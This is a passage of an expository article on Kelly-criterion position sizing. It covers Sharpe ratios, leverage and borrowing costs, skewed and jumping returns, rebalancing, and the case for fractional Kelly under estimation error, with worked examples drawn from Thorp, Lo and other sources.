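An investor loses growth equal to half the squared gap between the Sharpe ratio and the portfolio's volatility. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, an investor who runs a volatility of either 20% or 60% loses 2 percentage points of growth a year.

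Brockwell uses the formulas in reverse to estimate a fund's Sharpe ratio and its position size relative to Kelly from its published returns. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund had an average log return of 49% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with a standard deviation of 18.7%. If cash earned nothing, these figures imply a Sharpe ratio of 2.72 and positions of about 7% of the Kelly size. At the full Kelly size, the formula implies that the fund's wealth would grow about fortyfold every year, which is impossible for a fund that has to find someone to trade with, so the 7% figure does not show that the fund was too cautious.

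### The same mix, in any amount

With several assets, the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio is also the Kelly mix. Changing the size of a portfolio without changing its proportions leaves the Sharpe ratio the same, because doubling every position doubles both the excess return and the standard deviation. The best growth rate for those proportions is r + S²/2, where r is the risk-free rate and S is the Sharpe ratio. So the investor can find the Kelly portfolio by choosing the proportions with the highest S and then scaling the positions until the portfolio's volatility equals S.

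The two assets in the earlier table of correlations have Sharpe ratios of 0.30 and 0.27. At a correlation of 0.5, the Kelly portfolio splits its holdings 52:48 between them. That split has a Sharpe ratio of 0.33, the highest of any split. Half the square of that ratio is the 5.4% of extra growth in the table.

For two assets with Sharpe ratios S_1 and S_2 and correlation ρ, the best combined ratio satisfies

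S² = S_1² + (S_2 − ρS_1)²/(1 − ρ²).

If the assets are uncorrelated, their squared Sharpe ratios add, and so does the extra growth they provide. Two uncorrelated funds, each with a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, make a portfolio with a ratio of 0.57 and twice the extra growth of either fund. If S_2 = ρS_1, the second asset adds nothing to the portfolio, even if its own Sharpe ratio is high. For the pair discussed earlier, this happens at a correlation of 0.889.

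Sharpe likewise argues in *Mutual Fund Performance Measurement* that his ratio is inappropriate for choosing the funds in a portfolio of several, because it is based on a fund's total risk instead of what the fund adds to the portfolio's risk. He also rejects the idea that any other single number could work in most cases.

The Sharpe ratio also does not determine the size of the position. If S = 0.4, an investor who holds a tenth of the Kelly portfolio and one who holds three times the Kelly portfolio both have a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, but the first investor's wealth grows 1.5 percentage points faster than cash and the second's grows 24 points slower.

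Sharpe considers an investor who buys a fund and sells short its benchmark. The best position size is t/2 times the mean difference between the fund's and benchmark's returns, divided by the variance of that difference, where t is the investor's risk tolerance. This position adds a standard deviation to the portfolio equal to t/2 times the Sharpe ratio of the difference. A Kelly investor has t = 2, and a half-Kelly investor has t = 1.

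### Months and years

A Sharpe ratio depends on the length of the period. If returns in different periods are independent, the mean excess return grows in proportion to time and the standard deviation grows only with the square root of time, so the ratio also grows with the square root of time. The Kelly fraction doesn't change, because mean and variance both grow in proportion to time. Here is the asset with an excess return of 6% a year in the continuous-time model.

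| Period | Excess return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Kelly fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.024% | 0.94% | 0.025 | 2.67 |
| One month | 0.5% | 4.3% | 0.115 | 2.67 |
| One year | 6% | 15% | 0.4 | 2.67 |
| Four years | 24% | 30% | 0.8 | 2.67 |

We therefore need to know the period to judge whether a Sharpe ratio of 0.8 is good. Mixing periods can also easily make the Kelly fraction badly wrong. An investor who divides the yearly ratio of 0.4 by the monthly volatility of 4.3% gets a fraction of 9.2, which is 3.5 times too large. At that fraction, wealth would shrink by about 41 log points a year relative to cash.

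The usual way to annualise a monthly Sharpe ratio is to multiply it by √12, or about 3.5. *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) shows that this is wrong except in special cases, because monthly returns may be correlated. Suppose each month's return has a correlation of 0.3 with the month before and none with earlier months. Good and bad months then tend to cluster. The yearly volatility is 4.3 times the monthly figure instead of 3.5 times, so multiplying by √12 overstates the yearly Sharpe ratio by about a quarter.

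In a sample of mutual funds and hedge funds, Lo found that a hedge fund's annual Sharpe ratio could be overstated by as much as 65%, and that correcting for this could change the funds' rankings dramatically. The error would be larger for someone using the figures to size a position, because the Kelly fraction divides by the variance. Suppose a fund reports stale prices for holdings that seldom trade, which smooths its monthly returns, and its true annual volatility is 65% higher than the figure calculated from those returns. The investor would hold 1.65² ≈ 2.7 times the Kelly amount, and wealth would grow more slowly than cash because the position is more than twice that amount.

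### When borrowing is limited

An investor can take full advantage of a high Sharpe ratio only if they can choose the position size freely. Suppose the investor may hold only one of two funds.

| | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Excess return | 4% | 8% |
| Volatility | 5% | 20% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Kelly fraction | 16 | 2 |
| Growth above cash with free borrowing | 32% | 8% |
| Growth above cash without borrowing | 3.9% | 6% |

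With free borrowing, A's maximum growth rate is four times B's, because growth depends on the square of the Sharpe ratio. But earning that 32% requires holding 16 times the investor's wealth in A, and the investor would lose everything if A fell by 6.25% before they could trade. Without borrowing, the investor puts all their money into one fund or the other, and B grows faster even though its Sharpe ratio is half as high. A grows faster only if the investor can hold at least 2.14 times their wealth in A.

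Suppose the investor can hold both funds and their returns are uncorrelated. With free borrowing, the best portfolio holds 16 times the investor's wealth in A and twice that wealth in B, so A makes up eight-ninths of it. Without borrowing, the best portfolio holds only B, because moving a dollar from B to A lowers the excess return by 4 cents and the reduction in variance is worth no more than that.

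The cost of borrowing matters as well as the limit. Thorp recalculates his S&P 500 example for an investor who earns 6% on cash but pays 8% to borrow. The Kelly fraction falls from 2.22 to 1.33, and the growth rate falls from 11.6% to 10.0%, barely above the 9.9% available without borrowing. The three links still hold for a borrower if we calculate the Sharpe ratio using the borrowing rate instead of the cash rate. The Sharpe ratio is then 0.03/0.15 = 0.2, the portfolio's volatility is 20%, and growth is 8% + 0.2²/2 = 10%. Once borrowing costs about 2.7 percentage points more than cash earns, fund B grows faster than fund A even with no limit on borrowing.

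Brockwell shows how a limit changes the mix of two real funds, one tracking the S&P 500 and the other holding long-term Treasury bonds, from 2001 to 2021. After a rough deduction for tax, and with cash earning nothing, the Sharpe ratios were 0.40 for stocks and 0.25 for bonds. The two tended to move in opposite directions, so the best mix had a Sharpe ratio of 0.59. The Kelly portfolio held 2.89 times wealth in stocks and 3.78 times wealth in bonds.

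Brockwell then limits total holdings to twice the investor's wealth. Shrinking the Kelly portfolio to 30% of its size meets this limit, with 0.87 times wealth in stocks and 1.13 in bonds, and keeps the highest Sharpe ratio. However, the portfolio that grows fastest under the limit holds 1.33 in stocks and 0.67 in bonds, because each dollar of the limited total earns more in stocks.

| | Growth rate per year | Volatility | Largest fall from a peak |
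|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly portfolio at 30% size | 8.9% | 18% | 42% |
| Fastest growth within the limit | 9.7% | 24% | 63% |

These results come from the same prices that Brockwell used to choose the weights, so they don't show how either portfolio would do on new data, but they do illustrate the trade-off that the limit involves. To gain 0.8 points of growth, the investor accepts a much larger fall in the 2008 crisis, and many people would prefer the first portfolio.

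Funds often limit their volatility rather than their borrowing, and the Sharpe ratio then ranks assets correctly. At a given volatility v, growth is r + Sv − v²/2, which is higher for the asset with the higher S. Nielsen gives the example of a hedge-fund trader who must keep the loss on 95% of days below 3%, which allows a yearly volatility of roughly 30%. With a Sharpe ratio of 1, the full Kelly portfolio would have a volatility of 100%. The trader can therefore hold only 30% of the Kelly portfolio, which gives about half the maximum growth above r.

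### When returns are skewed

The Sharpe ratio counts any deviation from the mean as risk, including a large gain, so improving an asset can lower its ratio. Suppose cash earns nothing and asset A gains 10% or loses 5% each period with equal chance. Asset B also loses 5% with probability 50%, but it gains 10% with probability 48% and 100% with probability 2%.

B never does worse than A and sometimes does much better, so it grows faster at every positive holding. But B's rare large gain raises the mean from 2.5% to 4.3% and the standard deviation from 7.5% to 15.6%, so its Sharpe ratio is lower.

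| | Asset A | Asset B |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio per period | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Holding from S/s, as a multiple of wealth | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Growth rate at that holding | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Best holding, as a multiple of wealth | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Growth rate at the best holding | 5.9% | 8.7% |

An investor who chooses by Sharpe ratio picks A, the wrong asset. An investor who picks B but uses the continuous-time formula to size the position holds a third of the right amount, and gets less growth than the formula would have given with A. Rare crashes have the opposite effect, because an asset exposed to them can have a high Sharpe ratio and still be safe to hold only in small amounts.

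The formula is slightly off for A too, because each period is a single large step. *When Harry Met Kelly* gives the exact fraction for an asset with two equally likely returns. In terms of the Sharpe ratio it is

(1 + r) S / (s(1 − S²)).

For A this is 4.44/(1 − 0.11) = 5. As with the earlier asset that gains 20% or loses 10%, the correction shrinks if the investor trades more often. If the one-period Sharpe ratio reached 1, even the worse of the two returns would match cash, and the best holding would have no limit.

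This correction raises the holding of B only from 1.8 to 1.9, when the right answer is 5.4. The formula treats an asset as if it had two equally likely returns, and *When Harry Met Kelly* warns that the approximation gets worse the more skewed the true returns are. Trading more often doesn't remove the problem if the large gain arrives all at once.

### How precisely can an investor measure the ratio?

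So far we have assumed that the investor knows the true Sharpe ratio. In practice investors calculate it from past returns, and Brockwell complains that people often use the same name for the true ratio and the estimate. The two can be far apart. Mohan, in *Andrew Lo Sharpe Ratio Statistics*, gives Lo's formula for the standard error, the typical size of the gap:

√((1 + S²/2)/T),

where T is the number of periods and S is the ratio for one period. The formula is for long records of independent returns.

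With ten years of monthly returns and a true yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.4, T is 120 and the monthly ratio is 0.115. The standard error is 0.092 for the monthly ratio, or 0.32 for the yearly one, so yearly estimates between 0.08 and 0.72 would be unsurprising. At a volatility of 15%, these estimates imply a Kelly fraction from about half of wealth to nearly five times wealth, and extra growth from 0.3% to 26% a year.

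Measuring returns more often hardly improves the estimate of the Sharpe ratio. Over ten years, the standard error of the yearly ratio is 0.33 with ten yearly returns and 0.32 with either 120 monthly or 2,520 daily returns. The standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, because the average return depends mostly on the starting and ending prices. An investor needs about 25 years of returns before an estimate of 0.4 is two standard errors above zero. By the same standard, it takes about 50 years to distinguish fund A from fund B if their ratios are 0.8 and 0.4 and their returns are uncorrelated.

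For shorter records, *Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond* (2018) derives the exact distribution of the estimated Sharpe ratio when returns are independent and normal. It is a rescaled noncentral Student's t distribution, because multiplying the estimated ratio by √T gives the t-statistic for testing whether a mean excess return differs from zero. Lo's result is the limit of this distribution as the record gets long.

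*Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) calls inference from the Sharpe ratio "routinely flawed" and identifies five recurring mistakes, beginning with reporting an estimate without its statistical significance.

### A Sharpe ratio for long-run growth

The usual Sharpe ratio describes returns over one period. Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, apply the same idea to the investor's long-run growth, in order to find out how much less than the Kelly amount to hold. They divide the growth rate by the standard deviation of log growth per period. In the continuous-time model with cash earning nothing, this "asymptotic Sharpe ratio" is

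S − fs/2.

The ratio of excess growth rate to volatility falls steadily as the holding f rises. It is close to the Sharpe ratio S for a tiny holding and exactly S/2 for the Kelly portfolio. An investor who maximised this ratio would therefore hold almost nothing.

Hakobyan and Lototsky therefore suggest maximising the growth rate minus γ times the variance of log growth, where γ measures how much the investor dislikes fluctuations. In the continuous-time model the objective is fm − f²s²/2 − γf²s², and the best holding is

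f*/(1 + 2γ).

With γ = ½ this is half Kelly, and with γ = 1 it is one-third Kelly. The result matches Merton's for an investor with a relative risk aversion of 1 + 2γ. An investor can use it to describe a fractional Kelly holding without mentioning utility, but it doesn't determine which fraction is right, since any fraction between zero and full Kelly is best for some γ.

The fractions are a little different for bets with large steps. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and pays even money, the Kelly stake is 50%. With γ = 1 the best stake is 20%, slightly more than a third of that. The smaller stake reduces the growth rate from 13.1% to 8.1% a toss, and the variance of log growth by 86%. (Hakobyan and Lototsky print that the stake is "nearly 30% lower", but it is 60% lower.)

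They also show that the order of wins and losses affects this ratio without affecting the best constant stake. Suppose the coin still lands heads 75% of the time overall, but with probability 71% after heads and 87.5% after tails. A bettor who always stakes the same fraction should still stake 50%, and the growth rate is the same as before. But runs of luck are now shorter, so log wealth fluctuates less and the asymptotic Sharpe ratio is 18% higher. (A bettor who noticed the pattern could do better by staking 42% after heads and 75% after tails, which raises growth to 14.6%.)

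In another of their examples, the Kelly fraction exists but the ordinary Sharpe ratio does not. An asset's return is the square of a standard Cauchy random variable, minus 1. Extreme values are so common that the mean return is infinite, yet the investor loses money in half of all periods and can lose almost everything invested. The average logarithm of wealth is still finite, because the logarithm grows so slowly for large gains. The Kelly fraction is one half, with a growth rate of 69% a period. Investing about a quarter of wealth gives the highest asymptotic Sharpe ratio, 0.41 compared with 0.38 at the Kelly fraction, but lowers the growth rate to 62%.

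## Where the continuous-time formula gives the wrong size

The formula (m − r)/s² can give the wrong holding even when the investor knows the asset's mean return m, its variance s² and the risk-free rate r. It is exact only if prices never jump and the investor can trade at every moment and borrow without limit at the rate that cash earns. For an asset that occasionally crashes, the formula can give almost three times the right holding, which is enough to bankrupt the investor.

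### The terms that the formula drops

Suppose cash earns nothing, and let x be the return on the whole portfolio over one period. Keeping only the first two terms of the series for log(1 + x) gives an approximate growth rate of

E[x] − E[x²]/2.

The average squared return equals the variance plus the square of the mean. With a fraction f in one asset, the approximation is therefore highest at

f = m/(s² + m²).

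*Kelly Criterion for Multivariate Portfolios* (Nekrasov, 2013) gives a version for several assets. It replaces the covariance matrix with the average products of the assets' excess returns, the terms that appear in the series. The continuous-time formula also drops m², which is harmless over short periods. For an asset with a mean return of 5% and a volatility of 15% a year, the squared mean is 11% of the variance over a year and 0.04% over a day.

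With several assets, the two versions give the same mix but different position sizes. Nekrasov's version divides every position by 1 + S², where S is the mix's Sharpe ratio over one trading period. For the earlier pair of assets with a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the positions from 1.11 and 1.04 times wealth to 1.00 and 0.94 with yearly trading. With monthly trading, the reduction is less than 1%.

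Byrnes and Barnett point out that m/(s² + m²) is always the smaller of the two answers, but it isn't always the better one.

| Bet or asset | Exact fraction | m/s² | m/(s² + m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-money coin that lands heads 75% of the time | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Gains 20% or loses 10%, equally likely | 2.50 | 2.22 | 2.00 |
| Gains 50% or loses 10%, equally likely | 4.00 | 2.22 | 1.54 |
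| Gains 1.5% with chance 99%, loses 50% with chance 1% | 1.31 | 3.75 | 3.62 |

An even-money bet has an average squared return of 1, so Nekrasov's version gives Kelly's p − q. Both approximations are too cautious in the next two rows and far too aggressive in the last. The third row is an example from Lototsky and Pollok's *Kelly Criterion*.

The most important dropped term usually depends on skewness, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Rare crashes make skewness negative. If the effect is small, it changes the best holding by a fraction roughly equal to the skewness times the one-period Sharpe ratio. With a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.115 and a skewness of −1, the best holding is about 12% smaller than the formula gives.

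### A rare crash

The effect is large for the asset in the last row of the table. If its returns are monthly, with a mean of 0.985% and a standard deviation of 5.1%, its annualised Sharpe ratio is 0.67, twice the ratio in Thorp's S&P 500 example. Dividing the mean by the variance gives a holding of 3.75 times wealth. The exact formula for two outcomes gives 1.31 times wealth, from 0.00985/(0.015 × 0.5).

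Until the first crash, an investor who holds 3.75 times their wealth sees it grow by 93% a year, compared with 26% for an investor who holds the exact amount. The crash then costs the first investor 188% of their wealth, so they owe 88 cents for every dollar they had. The chance of at least one crash in ten years is 70%.

The two-term approximation misses this because it assigns a finite fall in log wealth to every loss. At a holding of 3.75, it counts the crash as a fall of 3.6, although the investor has no wealth left and the logarithm is undefined. Adding the third term lowers the calculated holding to 1.92, and adding the fourth lowers it to 1.58. Halving the formula's holding isn't enough either. At 1.88 times wealth, the investor keeps about 6% of their money after each crash, and their wealth shrinks slowly in the long run.

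A ban on borrowing removes most of the danger. Both rules then put all the investor's money into the asset, and the money grows at 9.4% a year, compared with 10.3% at the exact holding with borrowing allowed.

### October 1987 and other jumps

Thorp uses the stock market crash of October 1987 to show why leverage is riskier than the continuous model implies. He puts the one-day fall in the S&P 500 at 23%, but that is about how much the Dow Jones index fell; the S&P 500 fell by about 20%. At Thorp's figure, an investor with $100 who had borrowed another $100 would have seen $200 of shares fall to $154, leaving $54 after the debt. Leverage would have risen from 2 to 2.85, and the investor would have had to sell $46 of shares to bring it back to 2.

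In the continuous model the investor sells as the price falls, so this investor would have kept about $59 if the same fall had been gradual. The gap between the losses from a sudden fall and a gradual one grows quickly with leverage. For Berkshire Hathaway, Thorp assumes a mean return of 20%, a volatility of 15% and a cash rate of 6%, which give a Kelly fraction of 6.22. At that leverage, a gradual fall of 23% would leave an investor with about $20 of every $100, but a sudden one would leave them owing $43. Thorp calls such leverage inadvisable, even though median wealth in the model would multiply 2.86 million times in 30 years, compared with 6,974 times at a leverage of 2.

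Lototsky and Pollok extend the growth formula to prices that jump. Suppose cash earns nothing, the price has drift μ and volatility σ between jumps, and it changes by a proportion J an average of λ times a year. The growth rate is then

g(f) = fμ − f²σ²/2 + λ log(1 + fJ),

and the best fraction solves

μ − fσ² + λJ/(1 + fJ) = 0.

They consider only fractions between 0 and 1, but the formula also works for fractions above 1, where the investor borrows, if no jump can wipe the investor out. The table applies it to an asset with Thorp's S&P 500 figures of 5% for excess return and 15% for volatility. Both figures include the jumps, which account for the same share of the variance in every row except the first.

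| Sudden falls | Best holding | Growth above cash at that holding | Growth above cash at 2.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 10%, every 2 years on average | 2.10 | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| 25%, every 12.5 years on average | 1.86 | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| 50%, every 50 years on average | 1.43 | 4.3% | Ruin |

The formula works well for frequent small jumps but fails for rare large ones. Trading more often doesn't fix this. Over shorter periods the Sharpe ratio falls, but jumps make the skewness rise in the same proportion, so their product stays the same.

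Some other complications don't change the formula. Lototsky and Pollok analyse an investor who makes a random number of trades, as someone with an uncertain retirement date might. In their example, long-run growth is random, but the fraction m/s² still maximises it.

### Trading at intervals

Even without jumps, no investor can trade at every moment. This hardly matters if the best fraction is between 0 and 1. Lototsky and Pollok simulated lognormal prices, the kind the continuous model produces, with a volatility of 100% and only ten trades per period. The best fractions were very close to the formula's.

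If prices are lognormal, as in the model of Laureti and colleagues, investors who borrow or sell short can be wiped out before their next trade, however soon it comes. The exact rule therefore gives a fraction of 1 whenever the continuous-time formula gives more than 1, and zero whenever the formula gives less than zero. In Thorp's S&P 500 example, even an investor who trades once a second should invest exactly all their wealth in the index, while one who trades continuously should invest 2.22 times their wealth.

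The exact rule excludes a holding of 2.22 times wealth because of a risk of ruin so small that anyone could sensibly ignore it. An investor who starts each year with that holding and doesn't trade again until the next would be ruined about once in 91,000 years. With monthly trading, the chance of ruin in any one month is about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

If returns are normally distributed, losses can be of any size, so any nonzero holding could be wiped out and the exact Kelly fraction is zero. *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* (2017) uses normal returns to argue that the theory can require bets far smaller than common sense would suggest. It contrasts this with a bettor who bets according to the empirical distribution of a limited sample. That bettor can stake much more, because such a sample will rarely contain a ruinous loss.

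### Why an earlier estimate was 117%

An investor therefore has to decide how bad a single period can be. Louis Rotando and Thorp did this in 1992 by assuming that yearly returns follow a normal curve cut off at three standard deviations on either side of the mean. They estimated that the best fraction to hold in the S&P 500 was 117% of wealth. Khanna (2016), in *The Kelly Criterion and the Stock Market*, quotes their inputs, a mean of 5.8% and a standard deviation of 21.6% over 59 years. Under these assumptions, the worst possible year was a loss of 59%, and any holding below about 1.7 times wealth was safe from ruin.

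The estimate of 1.17 is far below Thorp's 2.22 mainly because the inputs differ. With the inputs behind the lower estimate, the continuous-time formula gives 0.058/0.216² = 1.24, so yearly trading and the shape of the curve account only for the drop from 1.24 to 1.17. Thorp later assumed a slightly lower excess return, 5%, but a standard deviation of only 15%, which roughly halves the variance. The 59 years of data behind the lower estimate included most of the 1930s, when share prices were unusually volatile.

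The estimate also depends on two choices. If Rotando and Thorp had cut off the curve at five standard deviations, a loss of 102% would have been possible and the best fraction would have been below 98%. They counted the whole 5.8% mean return as a gain over cash. Khanna subtracts a 2.9% Treasury bond return from the same mean and gets a fraction of 62%.

### Borrowing costs and margin limits

In Thorp's S&P 500 example, each percentage point by which the loan rate exceeds the cash rate reduces the fraction by 0.01/0.0225 = 0.44. A premium of 2 points therefore gives the earlier figure of 1.33, and at 2.75 points the investor stops borrowing. At higher premiums the best fraction stays at 1, because the investor has no loan left to repay and money moved out of the index would earn only the 6% cash rate.

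Thorp thought that a large, well-connected investor might borrow at about 1 percentage point above Treasury bills. He put the prime rate, which banks charge their best customers, at about 3 points above. On his figures, someone who pays the prime rate shouldn't borrow at all. *Nash Bargaining Over Margin Loans to Kelly Gamblers* (2019) gets a fraction of 3.42 for the S&P 500 by assuming a compound growth rate of 9%, a volatility of 15% and borrowing at the Treasury yield. With a loan at 8%, the same growth rate and volatility give 1.08.

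Interest rates also vary, and the yearly return on Treasury bills ranged from 2.9% to 14.7% between 1975 and 1997. Thorp expected share returns to move opposite to interest rates, so he advised investors to re-estimate the fraction periodically.

Financing costs are especially damaging to hedges, which need large long and short positions. For the earlier pair of assets with a correlation of 0.99, the formula gives 9.05 times wealth in one and a short position of 10.16 times wealth in the other, for 6.8% of extra growth. Thorp's version of the formula includes the cost of borrowing and a lower interest rate on the proceeds of short sales. If each costs 1 percentage point, the total is 18% of wealth a year, far more than the hedge earns.

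Brokers also limit the size of positions. The company in Thorp's case study faced a 50% initial margin requirement, which limits total long and short positions to twice wealth. It also had to sell securities if its equity fell below 30% of their value. An investor who starts with leverage of 2 reaches that point after the securities fall by about 29%. After the 23% fall in Thorp's example, equity would be 35% of the securities' value, so the broker would not have forced a sale.

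### How often to rebalance

*When Harry Met Kelly* says investors trade at intervals because constant small adjustments are too expensive when each trade has a fixed cost, and because following the news takes effort, so investors reasonably check it only from time to time. For an asset with two equally likely returns, the paper suggests multiplying the continuous-time fraction by 1 + m. This raises the fraction for the asset that gains 20% or loses 10% from 2.22 to 2.33, which is closer to the exact 2.5. The correction is far too small to matter for an asset that crashes.

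In Thorp's case study, a portfolio of Berkshire Hathaway and BioTime with borrowing limited to 100% of wealth would have gained 118% between August 1997 and March 1998 without rebalancing, and 199% with one rebalancing in October. Both shares rose by more than 60%, so borrowing more after the first gains increased the return. If prices had fallen after October, the same trade would have increased the losses.

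In *Practical Implementation of the Kelly Criterion*, Carta and Conversano (2020) tested the formula on simulated and real prices. They first simulated an asset with a mean return of 12% and a volatility of 40%, with cash earning 1%, which gives a Kelly fraction of 0.69. They compared investing this fraction with investing half, double and triple as much. Full Kelly had the highest median wealth at every horizon. After 10,000 daily trades, triple Kelly had lost money in almost 80% of runs, close to the 79% that the continuous-time model predicts. The simulated prices never jumped, so these results confirm the formula only under conditions where it should work.

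In this model, expected wealth always rises with the fraction invested. Yet after 40,000 monthly trades, or more than 3,000 years, full Kelly also had the highest average wealth in Carta and Conversano's 1,000 runs. They took this as a sign that the long run had arrived, but the runs must not have included the rare, enormous fortunes that raise the average for larger fractions.

The test on real prices used 42 large European companies in the EuroStoxx 50 index. Each month from 2009 to 2018, it set new weights using the previous 24 months of returns, with no borrowing or short sales. The Kelly portfolio earned more than an equal split among the shares, but the portfolios with the highest estimated Sharpe ratio and the lowest estimated variance did not. The Kelly portfolio was also the most volatile of the four, and all four had similar Sharpe ratios when measured on the returns they actually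 earned.

Carta and Conversano then varied the window from two to nine years and used daily, weekly or monthly returns, rebalancing at the same frequency. The Kelly portfolio did best with two-year windows. Daily rebalancing gave higher growth and volatility than weekly or monthly rebalancing. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trading more often, because changing the frequency also changed the returns used to choose the weights. Weekly rebalancing usually did poorly, which is hard to explain if more frequent trading helps in itself.

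The study is also weak evidence about the formula's errors. Carta and Conversano maximised the mean-variance approximation and never compared the result with the exact log-optimal portfolio. Their ban on borrowing also prevented the largest errors. They included only companies with a full price history from 2000, which favours survivors, and they left out trading costs, which would reduce the gain most when rebalancing is daily.

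## Estimation error and betting less than the full Kelly amount

The Kelly formula requires the assets' true mean returns, which nobody knows. An investor who uses past averages instead loses growth, even without jumps, borrowing limits or trading costs, and the loss is larger with more assets and shorter records. With ten good assets and 20 years of data, the investor may do best to invest only about half the calculated amount in each asset. This justifies the customary "half Kelly" even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

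### What estimated means cost

Suppose an investor can hold k assets in the continuous-time model. The investor knows the assets' covariance matrix C but estimates the column vector of their true excess returns, μ, with their average excess returns over the past T years, μ̂. The investor therefore holds F̂ = C⁻¹μ̂ instead of the true Kelly portfolio, F* = C⁻¹μ.

Growth is a parabola with its peak at F*, so the investor loses half the variance of the difference between the two portfolios:

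½ (F̂ − F*)′ C (F̂ − F*) = ½ (μ̂ − μ)′ C⁻¹ (μ̂ − μ),

where the prime turns a column into a row. If returns are independent over time, the errors in the averages have covariance matrix C/T. Multiplying by C⁻¹ cancels C and leaves k squared errors, which each average 1/T. The expected loss of growth is therefore

k/(2T).

The investor also overestimates the portfolio's growth. If S is the Sharpe ratio of the true Kelly portfolio, the best possible growth above cash is S²/2. The investor's estimate from the data, ½ μ̂′C⁻¹μ̂, averages S²/2 + k/(2T), but the growth the investor will get averages S²/2 − k/(2T). The estimate is therefore too high by k/T on average.

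For one asset with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and four years of data, the best possible growth is 12.5% a year above cash. The expected loss from estimation error is also 12.5%, so the investor's expected growth is no better than cash. On average, though, the investor calculates growth of 25% above cash. There is a 68% chance that the investor's wealth will grow faster than cash, but a 16% chance that the estimated Sharpe ratio is over twice the true value and a 16% chance that it is negative, in which case the investor sells a good asset short.

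An investor who keeps updating the averages loses about k/(2t) in year t. Over T years these losses add up to roughly (k/2) log T, which has the same form as the regret of Cover's universal portfolio, a method that doesn't estimate a distribution.

### How much of the calculated portfolio to hold

If the investor holds a share c of every calculated position, the expected loss relative to the true Kelly portfolio is

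(1 − c)² S²/2 + c² k/(2T).

The first term is the growth that the investor gives up by betting less. The second is the cost of the errors, which falls with the square of c because smaller positions contain smaller mistakes. The total is lowest at

c = S²/(S² + k/T),

where expected growth above cash is c times the maximum, S²/2.

| Assets | Sharpe ratio | Years of data | Best possible growth | Average calculated growth | Expected growth at full size | Best share | Expected growth at best share |
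|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 12.5% | 25% | 0% | 0.50 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25 | 12.5% | 14.5% | 10.5% | 0.86 | 10.8% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 20 | 32% | 57% | 7% | 0.56 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 5 | 32% | 132% | −68% | 0.24 | 7.8% |

With ten assets and 20 years of data, investing half of the calculated Kelly portfolio gives almost the same expected growth as investing the best fraction of it. With only five years of data, half is more than twice the best fraction, and expected growth is lower than that of cash.

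In *The Axiomatic Trader*, Jiayu Li (2026) derives a limit of the same form, 1/(1 + ϰ), where ϰ is the share of the information in the data that the investor has used up. Here ϰ corresponds to k/(TS²). When ϰ reaches 1, the limit is half Kelly, and full Kelly has no expected excess growth. Searching for a strategy also uses up information. The paper limits the logarithm of the number of strategies an investor may test to roughly S²T/2, which allows only three or four strategies with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and ten years of data.

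The investor doesn't know S either. The squared Sharpe ratio calculated from the data, Ŝ², averages S² + k/T, so a natural estimate of the best share is 1 − (k/T)/Ŝ². This estimate is imprecise. In the example with ten assets and 20 years, it is 0.30 if Ŝ² is one standard deviation below its average and 0.68 if Ŝ² is one standard deviation above.

### Why estimates tend to be too high

Thorp argues for fractional Kelly without using sampling theory, by asking what happens if the true mean differs from the estimate. The table shows growth above cash as a multiple of the growth the investor calculated for full Kelly.

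| True excess return | Half Kelly | Full Kelly | One and a half times Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the estimate | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Equal to the estimate | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| One and a half times the estimate | 1.25 | 2 | 2.25 |

A full Kelly investor loses the same amount of growth, 0.25, whether the true excess return is half or one and a half times the estimate. That is all the available growth in the first case and a ninth of it in the second. If both errors were equally likely, the table would give no reason to bet less than full Kelly. Thorp argues that forecasts of unusually high returns are more likely to be too high than too low. A system's apparent success may be the result of data mining, and a system that does work attracts money that pushes its returns down. He therefore recommends betting at least half, but less than all, of the calculated Kelly amount.

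The formula for the best share assumes that an asset's past average return is equally likely to be above or below its true average. But if an investor picks an asset because its past average is high, that average is probably too high, and the right share is then lower than the formula gives.

### High correlations and estimated covariances

If the investor knows C, high correlations do not change the expected loss, but they make the positions extreme. *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) describes two assets with a correlation of 0.99, each with a mean return of 8% and a volatility of 20%. A fully invested portfolio should hold equal amounts of both. If the investor estimates the first mean at 9% instead of 8%, the calculated weights become 635% and −535%.

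Suppose two assets each have an average return of 8% a year and volatility of 20%, their correlation is 0.99, and cash earns nothing. A Kelly investor who can borrow freely and mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9% would hold 13.6 times wealth in that asset and sell short 11.4 times wealth of the second. The investor's wealth would grow at 1.8% a year, compared with 8.0% if the estimate were correct. An error of one percentage point is unremarkable, since after ten years of data the estimated difference between the two average returns has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points.

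The extreme positions also depend on the correlation estimate being right. If the true correlation is 0.97, wealth shrinks by 10.7% a year. A portfolio split equally between the two assets would grow at nearly the same rate under either correlation.

Estimated covariances cause a further problem even if the means are right, because the inverse of an estimated covariance matrix is too large on average. With n independent, normally distributed observations of k assets, the average inverse is

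(n − 1)/(n − k − 2)

times the true one. For 50 assets and 120 monthly returns this is 1.75, so the investor's positions are 75% too large on average. *High-dimensionality effects in the Markowitz problem and other quadratic programs*, published in 2012, likewise shows that portfolios based on estimated inputs have biased weights and more risk than the investor calculates. With daily returns over the same ten years, the factor falls to 1.02. More frequent data therefore improve the covariances, although they do almost nothing for the means.

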